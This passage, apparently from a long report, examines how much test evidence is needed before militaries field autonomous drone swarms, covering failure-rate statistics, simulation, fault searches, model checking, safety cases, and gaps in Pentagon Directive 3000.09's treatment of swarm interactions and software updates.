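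An army can reasonably rely on prior evidence if it comes from nearly the same software, used in similar conditions, and if analysts record how much weight they give it before they see the results of the new trials. They must also count each piece of evidence only once. A developer who is confident because of last month's test flights, for example, cannot also count those flights as new evidence. Evidence for a new swarm will often fail the first requirement, because only the swarm's parts have long records.

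### When a good record stops applying

Even a long record applies only to conditions like those the swarm flew in. Suppose a swarm fails on 0.1% of flights with clear radio and on 5% of flights under jamming. If testers jam one flight in ten, they will measure a failure rate of about 0.6%. If the enemy then jams eight flights in ten, the rate rises to 4%, although the swarm has not changed. Littlewood and Strigini write that nobody knows how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on software, so there is no reliable way to convert a failure rate from one environment to another.

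A change of terrain can have the same effect. In a Pentagon test in June 2026, according to InternetUA's account of the Bloomberg article, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations. A defence official thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training to identify white Toyota Hilux pickups in the desert. Human commanders rejected the targets. Good results in desert tests would have given little warning of this mistake.

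Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make software, so testers cannot simply assume that a new version is at least as good as the old one. A strict tester would start counting flights again from zero after every change. If a developer releases a new version every 150 flights, the strict bound can then never fall below 2%, however long the programme runs. Starting from zero is about right when a change alters how drones respond to their neighbours, but too severe when engineers can show that it affects only the colour of a warning light.

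Results from small groups are also weak evidence about large ones, because errors that grow along a line of drones may be harmless with five drones but cause collisions with twenty. Biggs (2026), in *Auterion's CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy*, reports Meier's view that once a force has thousands of drones, the issue becomes how to network them and keep them from colliding, rather than whether a drone can fly.

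Unlike the traffic around a driverless car, an enemy will study a swarm and look for situations that confuse it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that target-recognition software needs a continuous supply of new battlefield data, because opponents keep improving their methods of evasion. A failure rate measured in spring trials may therefore be too low by autumn. In the simulations by Yao and colleagues, a deliberate search found many more failures than a random one. Ordinary trials are more like the random search, so a capable enemy may find failures that they missed.

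### What the British trials add

Dstl's statement on the British Army's recent trials gives eight aircraft and eight weeks of experiments, but no number of flights, so outsiders cannot calculate a bound. If the Army had flown all eight aircraft together five times each working day, it would have made 200 group flights. Even with no failures, the bound would be 1.5%. Counting each aircraft separately would give 1,600 flights and a bound of 0.19%, which would be far too optimistic for any failure that the aircraft share. Dstl also tested two competing systems, one from BlueBear and one from a group led by Applied Intuition, and does not say how the flying was divided between them. Flights without failures on one system would be little evidence that the other is reliable.

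Defence Online (2021) does give a count for an older British trial, reporting more than 220 sorties in two weeks at RAF Spadeadam in Cumbria, with three operators flying five types of fixed-wing drone. UK Defence Journal gives the size of the swarm as up to 20. A sortie normally means one flight by one aircraft. Neither account gives the number of failures, but if all 220 sorties succeeded and were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.4% per sortie. If the drones always flew in groups of 20, however, there were only 11 group flights, and even if all 11 succeeded, the failure rate per group flight could be as high as 24%. There were probably more group flights than that, since not every flight will have used all 20 drones.

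Eight weeks of field trials will reveal most faults that occur on one flight in 20, and soldiers learn things about using a swarm that failure rates don't measure. But the published record is not enough to set a useful upper limit on how often rare interaction failures happen.

### What 6,000 strikes in Ukraine add

Auterion's count of about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine may provide no direct evidence about interaction failures. InternetUA reports that the drones with Auterion's technology there operate autonomously and singly. If so, none of the strikes involved coordination. If somebody had checked every strike and found no wrong target, the rule of three would put the rate of such errors below 1 in 2,000, but only for drones operating singly.

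Even for single drones, the strikes are not a clear record, because calculating a failure rate also requires the number of launches and how many went wrong. Meier says that hundreds of the strikes used automatic target recognition, so the thousands of others provide no evidence of how well the software recognises targets. Ukraine's armed forces told Bloomberg they could not comment.

Failures are also hard to count in combat. When an attack drone disappears, the enemy may have shot it down or jammed it, or its own software may have failed. The wreck is usually behind enemy lines or destroyed. With a swarm, investigators would also have to work out whether one drone had interfered with another. Causes are easier to identify on a test range, which has cameras and complete flight logs, but trials there don't involve a real enemy.

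Other large numbers from Ukraine have the same gap. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) attributes that three-month figure to a defence source. The Hornet can detect and follow targets by itself, so Ukraine evidently trusts such weapons enough to use them in quantity, but the figure doesn't include how many hit the targets their operators intended.

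The record may soon seem more relevant to swarms than it is. Auterion (2026) announced in July that it had begun delivering 50,000 Shrike attack drones with its guidance equipment to Ukraine, and that a later software update could enable them to swarm without hardware changes. After such an update, months of single strikes would be good evidence about the airframe, the camera and the final approach to the target, but not about the rules by which the drones share out targets, which would be new.

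### Near misses

Near-accidents happen more often than accidents, so testers can learn from them sooner. Bishop (2016) made this point in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND study. Crashes are far more frequent than deaths, and seat belts and airbags will keep some crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. Testers need about one million miles to show that driverless cars are no worse than human drivers if they count crashes, compared with 275 million if they count deaths. Thomas (2016) replied, under the same title, that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers do.

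Swarm testers could record each flight on which two drones came within a metre of each other. If one such flight in 200 ends in a collision, a limit of one collision in 10,000 flights is equivalent to one close pass in 50 flights. Testers could then show that the swarm meets the limit with 150 flights without a close pass, instead of 30,000 without a collision. The weak point is the one-in-200 figure, which has to come from real data and may be much higher in strong wind or in a tighter formation.

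The white pickups were a near miss too. People refused the targets, so a report that counted only attacks on civilians would have recorded no failures. At least two things went wrong at once, because the pickups were outside the area of operations and a simple location check should have excluded them whatever they looked like. But the public account doesn't give the number of vehicles the drones assessed, so nobody outside the programme can calculate a failure rate.

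Multiplying the software's error rate by the operator's would probably underestimate the risk of an unintended engagement, because operators are likely to do worse than usual on the cases that fool the software. A tractor that the software mistakes for a missile launcher may also look like one to a person viewing a small, blurred picture.

Butler and Finelli describe the same problem in backup software. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and the testers might conclude that the failures were independent.

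### Secrecy and selective reporting

People choose which trials to publicize, and they tend to choose successful ones. In January 2026, drones running Auterion's software destroyed three inflatable tanks in Florida in a coordinated attack with live explosives. In Auterion's announcement, Meier said the company had proved that autonomous swarms multiply the strength of an individual soldier. The test proved that such an attack is possible, but it is weak evidence of reliability. With 95% confidence, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%, since a system that failed 19 times out of 20 would still have a 5% chance of passing a single test.

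Competitions can mislead even if every participant is honest. Suppose that 25 companies each fly ten missions, and that all their swarms have the same 20% failure rate. Each company has about an 11% chance of completing all ten without a failure, so two or three will probably do so by luck. If the army picks one of these as the winner and cites its ten successful missions, it will overstate the swarm's reliability. New missions by the winner would show this fairly quickly, as long as the army counts them separately from the original ten.

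Secrecy makes a lack of reported failures hard to interpret. If only one swarm failure in ten becomes public, then after three serious failures there is still a 73% chance ($0.9^3$) that outsiders will hear of none of them.

Armies have a good reason to keep failure rates from the public. An enemy who learned that a formation breaks up when it loses 40% of its messages would know how much jamming to aim for. But the people who decide whether to use the swarm need the number of group flights for each software version, with every failure and near miss, including the flights that the developer considers unrepresentative. No list of successful demonstrations can replace that record, because nobody can calculate a failure rate from successes alone.

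## Can simulation, mathematical proof and safety cases replace missing experience?

An army that needs 3,000 failure-free group flights but can afford only 200 will look for cheaper evidence. A computer can simulate thousands of flights, a proof can cover an unlimited number, and engineers writing a safety case can consider failures that no flight has yet produced. But all three methods rely on a description of the swarm, so they can replace much of the flying needed to find rare failures only if that description includes whatever causes them.

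### Simulation

A simulator runs the drones' software with models of their motors, sensors and radios, in a given mission and weather, and records each simulated flight. In the simplest approach, testers vary the starting positions and the wind at random and count the failures. By the rule of three, a million runs without a failure put the failure rate in the simulator below about 3 in a million, a limit too low to establish on any test range. But if real drones collide on one flight in 100 because of something the simulator leaves out, such as the air from one another's rotors, those runs provide no evidence about the collisions.

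Simulators often leave out radio problems. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes outdoor flights of eight quadcopters running software that checks for possible collisions during the flight. Every half-second, each drone calculates a box containing everywhere it could be in the next four seconds, allowing for GPS errors, and broadcasts it. If a drone's box overlaps one it receives, the drone brakes and hovers. The researchers had chosen these time settings in a simulator with an ideal radio network. In flight, each drone received on average only about 60% of the expected messages, and the slowest message took almost 2.8 seconds to arrive.

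The drones still avoided every collision, even when the researchers ordered all eight to the same point. One likely reason is that each box covers eight half-second periods, so a drone can miss several messages in a row and still have a valid box. If 40% of messages go missing independently, the chance of missing eight in a row is $0.4^8$, or about 1 in 1,500. Jamming would make messages go missing together, so the chance could be far higher. Only six flights used all eight drones, so the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 39%.

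Phillips and colleagues calculated that each drone's computer was fast enough for a swarm of 3,968, but they expect the radio network to become overloaded at a much smaller size. A simulator that assumes perfect radio would not show this limit. Few researchers measure such gaps between simulation and reality. Of the 330 papers on swarms and groups of robots that Phillips and colleagues surveyed, only 8% included outdoor experiments, and only 1% involved more than three aircraft.

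### Searching for failures on purpose

Random runs mostly cover ordinary flights, whereas a deliberate search concentrates on situations engineers suspect are dangerous, as the SwarmFuzz tools did with false positions. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) applied such a search to Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system their own group had been developing for eight years.

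Each Drone Response aircraft runs two main programs. The autopilot keeps it in the air, and the mission software controls where it goes. A human pilot can also take over with a handheld controller. Each program has its own set of modes, such as taking off, hovering and landing, and problems can arise when the two programs register the drone as being in different modes.

The researchers listed hazards, specified which combinations of modes, commands, delays and disturbances to try, and wrote rules for deciding whether a flight had failed. In 248 hours, their program ran 11,160 simulated flights, of which 77 failed. It grouped similar failures and varied the conditions around them to find the smallest set of conditions that caused each one.

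One fault affected pilots who tried to take manual control during take-off. In 20 runs at each range of delays, every attempt made within the first second failed, as did 65% of those made between one and five seconds. All later attempts worked. The team had not known that the command worked reliably only after the autopilot had handed control to the mission software. Tests that always waited ten seconds would have missed the fault.

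The search produced 11 cases, which the researchers examined with the help of the system's lead architect. They concluded that eight were real faults and three were false alarms caused by mistakes in the researchers' own rules for judging flights. Over 18 months, the developers had found only one of the eight by their usual methods, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. This is strong evidence that a deliberate search can find faults that ordinary testing misses, although it comes from a single system.

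The researchers then tried to reproduce six of the faults with a real drone, and four appeared. In one of them, the drone switched rapidly between landing and flying its mission, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The two that did not appear involved a geofence, a virtual boundary the drone is not supposed to cross. In the simulator, the drone had been slow to obey the pilot or had ignored the command, but the real drone obeyed. A simulator can therefore also produce failures that would not happen with a real drone. These waste developers' time and could lead an army to reject a sound system.

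As with SwarmFuzz, the share of runs that failed is not a failure rate for real missions. Chambers and colleagues also warn that their method is not guaranteed to find every fault. It tries only the combinations that someone has written down, and each test they describe used a single drone. Searching for faults in a swarm would also require varying what the other drones do.

### Proof by model checking

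Model checking tests whether a property always holds under a simplified set of rules. It follows every move the rules allow and either shows that the property holds or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks the property.

Suppose two drones, A and B, share an alley that is wide enough for only one. Each can be away from the alley, approaching it or inside it, which makes nine combinations. The rule is that a drone may start its approach if the other is not inside. Starting with both drones away, a model checker would find this counterexample:

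1. A sees that the alley is empty and starts its approach.
2. B also sees that the alley is empty and starts its approach.
3. A enters.
4. B enters, and both are inside.

The designer changes the rule so that a drone may start its approach only if the other is away. The checker can now reach only five of the nine combinations, and "both inside" is not one of them. This proves that the drones never share the alley, however many times they pass through it, which no number of test flights could show.

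However, the model assumes that each drone's information about the other is always current. If messages take time, both drones can start their approach together and meet in the alley. A model checker will find this too, but only if somebody puts the delay into the model.

Some model checkers also calculate probabilities, such as the chance that both drones are inside within ten minutes. These checkers need other probabilities as input, such as the chance that a message arrives late, and their results can be no more reliable than those inputs.

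The number of combinations limits what engineers can check. A computer may be able to check the 60 million in the earlier ten-drone example if it doesn't have to simulate each flight, but adding positions, speeds and delays soon makes the number too large. Such mathematical methods are generally called formal verification. Chambers and colleagues consider them impractical for a whole system like theirs and say that engineers currently use them only on well-defined parts.

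Learned controllers are even harder to verify because they have no readable rules. A neural network turns sensor readings into commands through thousands of numbers set during training, and engineers have to prove that its output stays acceptable for every input in some range. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, tried this with a small gliding drone meant to follow a set path. They found that the training methods they tested made the controller more robust, but they judged the benefits limited and found that the available tools still had shortcomings. Their study covered a single drone. In a swarm, each network's output would change what the other drones' sensors pick up, so engineers would have to check the networks together.

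### Generating every sequence of events

*UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes* (Revill, 2016), a master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, uses a coarser description to study search-and-rescue missions, written in a modelling language called Monterey Phoenix. The user describes separately what each participant can do, including the drones and their operator, and then adds rules that link them. For example, someone must send a message before anyone can receive it. The program generates every sequence of events that the descriptions and rules allow, up to a set size. A person then looks through the sequences for unwanted behaviour, or writes a condition for the computer to check.

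In one small example, two drones from opposing sides each fire at the other once. There are four possible outcomes: both drones survive, both are lost, only the first survives, or only the second survives. These can be listed by hand, but the number of possible sequences rises steeply as each side gets more drones.

Revill modelled seven kinds of failure, including loss of GPS, a failed autopilot and low fuel. In the first version of the model, a drone flew home when it had just enough fuel to get there, and landed if it had too little. In some of the generated sequences, a drone found a possible survivor and immediately left because its fuel was low. The drone followed its rule correctly, but the rule put a replaceable aircraft ahead of a person's life. Revill proposed letting the operator keep the drone on the target until its fuel ran out, or sending the nearest other drone to take over.

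He also found an inconsistency between the responses to two other failures. A drone that crossed its boundary would delete its stored route before returning home, since the route might have caused the problem. Deleting the route also made sense when a drone returned home after losing contact with its camera or other equipment, but the response to that failure didn't include it. Each response looked reasonable on its own, and he noticed the difference only when he compared them.

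Checking only small sets relies on the small scope hypothesis, which holds that most design errors already show up in small examples. Revill cites a test by his adviser, Kristin Giammarco, who raised the limit from 3 to 20 in a model of a different system and found no new behaviour. The hypothesis is plausible for events in the wrong order, such as a drone leaving too early, but much less so for errors that grow along a line of drones. Someone who checked only the first three drones in the earlier example for collisions would have found none.

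Leaving a participant out of a model can also lead to surprises. At an American exercise in 2010, a sea hawk attacked and disabled a small drone during a demonstration for senior officials. Revill notes that the method might reveal such an event only if the user had included wildlife as a participant. More importantly, his own models omit messages between drones, which he left to future work. They are therefore better evidence about how a drone interacts with its operator than about how drones affect one another.

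### Five robots in a cloakroom

Since each method leaves something out, researchers at the University of Bristol combined several. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, studied five wheeled robots that fetch coats in a public cloakroom. The robots wandered at random around an arena 3.7 m square, looking for three carriers, which are small platforms for holding items, and took them to a delivery area. The researchers concentrated on two safety requirements:

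- No robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one may enter the amber zone around it.
- Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area for more than ten seconds.

They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and 10 in a detailed one that included friction, collisions and sensor noise. They used data from both to build mathematical models, then checked about 55 properties of those models with a model checker. Finally, they ran five trials with real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds.

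At every level, robots broke the fire-exit rule. In the model based on the simple simulation, the checker produced a counterexample in which a robot was in the red zone by the eleventh time step, about 11 seconds after the start. But the levels disagreed about how serious the problem was:

| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
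| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The simple simulation gave an even more optimistic result. In the model built from it, a robot was in the red zone for 14 of 200 one-second steps. If the cloakroom's owner had accepted an average of 60 seconds, the robots would have met that limit in both simulations but exceeded it in the real trials. Simulation correctly predicted that the robots would block the exit but underestimated how long they would block it.

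The real figures are also uncertain, because the robots moved at random, there were only five trials, and the tracking cameras sometimes lost sight of a robot, once for 22.8 seconds. Still, all three real figures were well above the simulated ones, so chance probably does not explain the whole difference.

The levels of evidence were not fully independent. The mathematical models took their probabilities from the simulations, so their agreement with the simulations was not separate confirmation. The real robots ran the same code as the detailed simulation, which made the two easier to compare but meant that any programming mistake would appear in both. The model checking was still useful. For example, it showed that robots in the simple simulation spent more time avoiding things than working, which might lead to a jam in which they all kept moving but none made progress.

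The rule about standing still had much weaker support, because the team checked it only with data from the simple simulation. Its strictness also depends on the size of the group. "Fewer than 10%" allows nine stopped robots in a group of 100 but none in a group of five. A limit written for a large swarm may therefore be far too strict for the small one that testers can afford, and passing or failing it there is weak evidence of how the large one would behave.

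### Hazard analysis

Somebody has to decide what counts as a failure in a simulation or proof and which conditions to include. Hazard analysis is the organised way of doing this. Participants use a description of the system and their own knowledge to list possible failures, with their causes and effects.

Kaloudi and Li, in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, a 2021 conference paper, compared four such methods for a hypothetical drone swarm. In their scenario, false sensor data gives the drones a wrong estimate of their situation, which then leads to wrong commands. They considered seven sources of trouble, including tightly linked parts, feedback between parts, changes over time and deliberate attack. This table simplifies their findings:

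| Method | How it works | Strength | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA-SafeSec | Starts from losses to avoid and looks for commands that could cause them | Interactions, feedback and changes over time | Probabilities, learned controllers, the attacker's point of view |
| FMVEA | Lists how each part could fail or be open to attack | Useful early in design | Interactions between parts, learned controllers |
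| Bayesian networks | Link causes and effects with probabilities | Uncertain or incomplete information | Feedback, changes over time, unlikely conditions |
| Aven's unified framework | Traces events forwards to effects and backwards to causes | Uncertainty in both causes and effects | Complex interactions, feedback, unlikely conditions |

For Russia's V2U drone, the choice of method could affect which hazards an analyst finds. An analyst using FMVEA would ask how the drone's camera, motor or radio might fail. An analyst using STPA-SafeSec would ask when the command "take over the next target" could be dangerous, and might then think of a drone that has merely lost sight of the one ahead. A list of broken parts would probably not include that case, because nothing has broken.

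Kaloudi and Li also write that Bayesian networks cannot identify how likely parts are to depend on one another. That seems too harsh, since such networks are designed mainly to represent dependence. The difficulty is that an analyst has to know about a link before drawing it. The comparison also relies on what other researchers had written about the methods. Kaloudi and Li did not have teams apply each method to the same swarm and count the failures they found, so the table shows expected rather than measured performance. They recommend using the methods together.

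### From hazards to a safety case

A safety case combines all this evidence into one argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a developer claims that its drones will not collide, based on the proof by Kondo and colleagues. That proof relies on a limit on message delays, which some delays exceeded in the team's own flights. No drones collided in those flights, so a test report could record a success. A good safety case would list the limit as an assumption, and a reviewer could then see that it was false.

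Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, set out a process for building such a case for a swarm. They start from the observation that existing robot standards cover individual robots but not harm that arises from their behaviour as a group. AERoS has six stages, which they illustrate with the same cloakroom:

| Stage | What the team does | Cloakroom example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describes the swarm, its surroundings and the group behaviour it wants, and sets safety requirements for the whole group | Robots must not block critical paths |
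| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable limits for normal operation and for faults | Fewer than one collision a day above 0.5 m/s without faults, and fewer than two with faults |
| 3. Data | Decides what the tests must cover, what each robot can know and how to measure success | Robots share data only within 5 m, and tests include failed radios |
| 4. Behaviour | Writes rules for each robot and tests what the group does | A speed limit for each robot, to prevent hard collisions |
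| 5. Verification | Chooses a method for each requirement and records the results | Simulation or physical tests for faulty wheels, model checking for robots that stand still |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the rules on real robots, records expected differences from the tests and tests again | A trial in a closed storage area, with a way to shut down every robot |

At each stage, the team writes one section of the argument and includes the evidence for that section. The six sections together form the safety case. If a later stage reveals a problem, the team goes back to an earlier one.

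The second stage is probably the most useful to an army, because it requires the developer to write down limits for the group before testing it. Otherwise, the developer could choose limits that the swarm has already met. But the process doesn't specify which limits an army should choose, and the cloakroom's figures can't be applied to an armed swarm. Abeywickrama and colleagues also leave out robots that learn, and they had not yet worked through the whole process for any system. AERoS is therefore a plan for collecting evidence, and there is little evidence so far that swarms built with it have fewer accidents.

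A safety case also goes out of date when the software or the surroundings change. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose linking each claim to the assumptions and proofs behind it. If a monitor on the robot detects that an assumption no longer holds, it reopens the claim. After a software update, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and produce new evidence where needed. This could help testers decide how much of a swarm's test record still applies after an update, so that they would not always have to repeat every test. But the researchers have worked out only the design stage in detail, and only for a single robot inspecting a hypothetical nuclear store.

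### Interactions that nobody included

All these methods cover only the interactions that somebody has modelled or thought to discuss. A simulator without radio delays cannot produce a collision caused by late messages, and a proof that assumes instant messages will rule that collision out. A safety case can make the omission easier to spot by listing assumptions, but people do not list assumptions they are unaware of making.

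Methods can have different blind spots, as supporters of combining them argue, but they can also share some. Suppose that simulation, model checking and hazard analysis each miss 20% of a swarm's faults. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of the faults get past all three ($0.2^3$). But if a quarter of the faults each method misses, or 5% of all faults, come from an interaction that nobody on the team has thought of, all three methods will miss those. At least 5% then get through, more than six times the first estimate. A second team that had not seen the first team's model might reduce this figure more than a fourth method used by the same people.

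Combining methods has not solved the problem in practice. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares several projects and lists what each left unresolved. One of them, a DARPA project on an underwater vehicle, used simulation, risk management, checks on its neural networks and monitoring during operation, among other methods. It did not resolve uncertainty about the environment or the vehicle's incomplete view of its surroundings.

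Real flights do not have this limit, because they can involve interactions that nobody has thought of, but too few flights take place to expose rare failures. Models are therefore best for finding rare failures that involve only known factors, such as a pilot's command that arrives during the first second of take-off, whereas flights are best for finding common problems that nobody expected, such as a radio network that loses 40% of its messages. Neither is likely to reveal a failure that is both rare and unforeseen.

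Experience can move some failures out of that last group. Chambers and colleagues recommend turning every unexpected behaviour, in simulation or in flight, into a new set of tests. One odd flight can then lead to thousands of simulated flights to explore what else might go wrong in similar conditions. But the models need a supply of real flights, so an army that cut its trials because it had a good simulator would gradually lose the means of improving it.

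Omissions are more dangerous when a swarm faces an enemy. The attacker in the study by Yao and colleagues shifted a drone's position by a constant amount, but a real attacker could vary the error or combine it with jamming. Newer work tries to include hostile conditions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes software that monitors reconnaissance swarms assisted by language models while they operate in contested areas. Larger physical trials and a formal argument that the software's combined checks are sound have yet to be done.

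Rarity offers some protection against accidental failures, even unforeseen ones, but much less once an enemy learns how to cause them. A pattern of interference that scatters the swarm might occur by chance on only one flight in 100,000, but an enemy who discovers it can produce it on every flight within range of the jammer.

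## What must be shown before a military may use a swarm?

Test flights, simulations and proofs all miss some failures, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. In the United States, the main rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires tests for all such weapons and senior officials' approval for some. The directive mentions emergent behaviour, but it deals with one weapon system at a time, and a swarm's behaviour can change even when the individual drones stay the same.

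The directive dates from 2012, and Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls the January 2023 version its first major update. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which set a 90-day deadline (3 September) and required a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text is the latest version known to be in force.

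### Which swarms need senior approval

The directive, published as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, meaning before troops can use it in operations. There are four exemptions:

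- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment and an operator can stop them.
- Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, under the same two conditions.
- Weapons that affect equipment without lethal or physical force, for example by jamming it.

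Unarmed drones are outside the directive altogether.

The first exemption probably covers most of the armed American swarms in this year's trials, because an operator chose or approved their targets. It can also cover a swarm that makes many of its own decisions. A "specific target group" may be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. An operator could therefore assign a swarm a formation of 20 tanks and let the drones divide the tanks among themselves. Russia's V2U drones could go wrong in this kind of task, but an American swarm doing it would not need senior approval.

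The need for senior approval depends mainly on who selects the targets, not on how much the drones affect one another. Fifty drones attacking targets that a person has chosen can still collide or follow one another to the wrong vehicle. A single drone that selects its own targets needs approval twice, even though there are no other drones for it to interfere with.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the rules on testing and legal review, which are in other parts of the directive.

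### Which tests the directive requires

The testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons. Tests and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that failures are unlikely and limited in their effects. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for instructions.

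The tests must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive mentions emergent behaviour only this once, and does not define it or say how many drones must fly together. A programme office could comply by searching thousands of simulated flights for failures, as Chambers and colleagues did, or perhaps by having engineers discuss what surprised them in a few trials. The list of points that senior officials must verify before they approve a weapon also omits emergent behaviour, so they may hear of it only through a general assurance that testing went well.

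The directive doesn't mention swarms or interactions between weapon systems. Its definition of failure includes a system's inability to perform as intended or designed. This covers an interaction failure if the "system" is the whole swarm. But if each drone counts as a separate system, two drones could collide while both performed as designed.

The directive requires only that the risk of unintended engagements fall to "acceptable levels" and that testing be stricter when a mistake would do more harm. It sets no maximum failure rate, number of trials or confidence level, so an office could choose a low confidence level to make its results look better.

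The list of what officials must verify before fielding a weapon does not include a maximum error rate. There is good reason not to set the same maximum for all weapons, since a rate that is tolerable for a swarm jamming radars at sea would be far too high for an armed swarm in a city. But officials could still set one for each weapon.

### When an update or a new partner changes the swarm

Suppose a brigade buys three types of drone from three makers. The scout is unarmed. The striker attacks vehicles that an operator selects. The interceptor protects the brigade's uncrewed trucks by shooting down incoming drones, and an operator can stop it. The directive does not cover the scout, and it exempts the other two from senior approval. All three may have passed their own tests without any senior official having to review them.

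A software update then sends the scout's detections straight to the strikers, which attack without waiting for the operator. Together they now select and engage targets by themselves, so they fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive requires senior approval when a modification turns an existing weapon into an autonomous one. This requirement works if someone recognises that the scout and strikers, which came from separate programmes, have become a single weapon system.

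Another update could alter a single number and make the strikers respond more strongly to changes in the gap ahead. In the earlier example of 20 drones flying in line, this might raise the factor by which each drone multiplies the error from 0.95 to 1.15. A 1 m error at the front, which would previously have shrunk to about 0.4 m by the twentieth drone, would now grow to about 14 m, more than the 10 m gap between drones.

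The directive requires tests after a change like this to check that critical safety features still work. Any new "operating state" of the weapon needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may mean retesting the whole system. But an update that only makes drones react more strongly may not add a state, so testers could comply without flying 20 drones together. Senior officials would not have to approve the update either, because the striker is still exempt. Even a swarm that had needed approval would need new approval only if its algorithms differed "substantially" from the approved version.

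A separate Pentagon instruction, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September. It requires people to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Code review is useful, but a reviewer would find no bug in the striker's new code, because the problem appears only when many drones run it together.

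The brigade might also add a decoy drone from a fourth maker, which flies among the strikers and broadcasts its position to them. The strikers' code stays the same. The directive can require a new senior review when algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change. It does not list adding a friendly system or enlarging the group. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the decoy changes the strikers' environment.

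| Change | More tests? | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Scouts trigger strikes without an operator | Yes | Yes, unless a defensive exemption applies |
| Drones react differently to their neighbours | Yes, but not necessarily with a full group | Only for a swarm that needs approval, and only if the change is substantial |
| The group grows from 8 drones to 50 | Only if monitoring shows a need | Not explicitly |
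| Another maker's drone joins, with no change to existing code | Only if monitoring shows a need | Not explicitly |
| A swarm with senior approval moves from desert to city | If monitoring shows a need | Yes, if this goes substantially beyond the approval |

Much therefore depends on monitoring. The directive requires the service that owns a weapon to watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. But if one service owns the striker and another owns the decoy, the directive makes neither responsible for how they behave together.

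It is also unclear how well monitoring works in practice. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the projects did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so the survey suggests a problem but cannot show how common it is.

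Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials interpret "substantially", because the Pentagon says little about its reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 report for Congress, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes much the same silence three years later.

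A wider definition of a weapon system could close part of the gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated, though not replaced. Under the CSIS proposal, the brigade's scout and striker would count as one system as soon as they shared targets. But almost any new link between drones could then lead to a review, so the Pentagon would need a quick way to clear harmless ones, such as a link that only reports battery levels.

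### What a legal review can ask about predictability

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is bound by the protocol. The United States has not ratified it, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

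Legal reviews therefore cover more than senior approvals do. In the brigade's case, lawyers would have to consider the new striker software even though the weapon is exempt from senior approval. The decoy might also need a review under Article 36, because a new combination of existing drones could be a new method of warfare, depending on how each state interprets "new".

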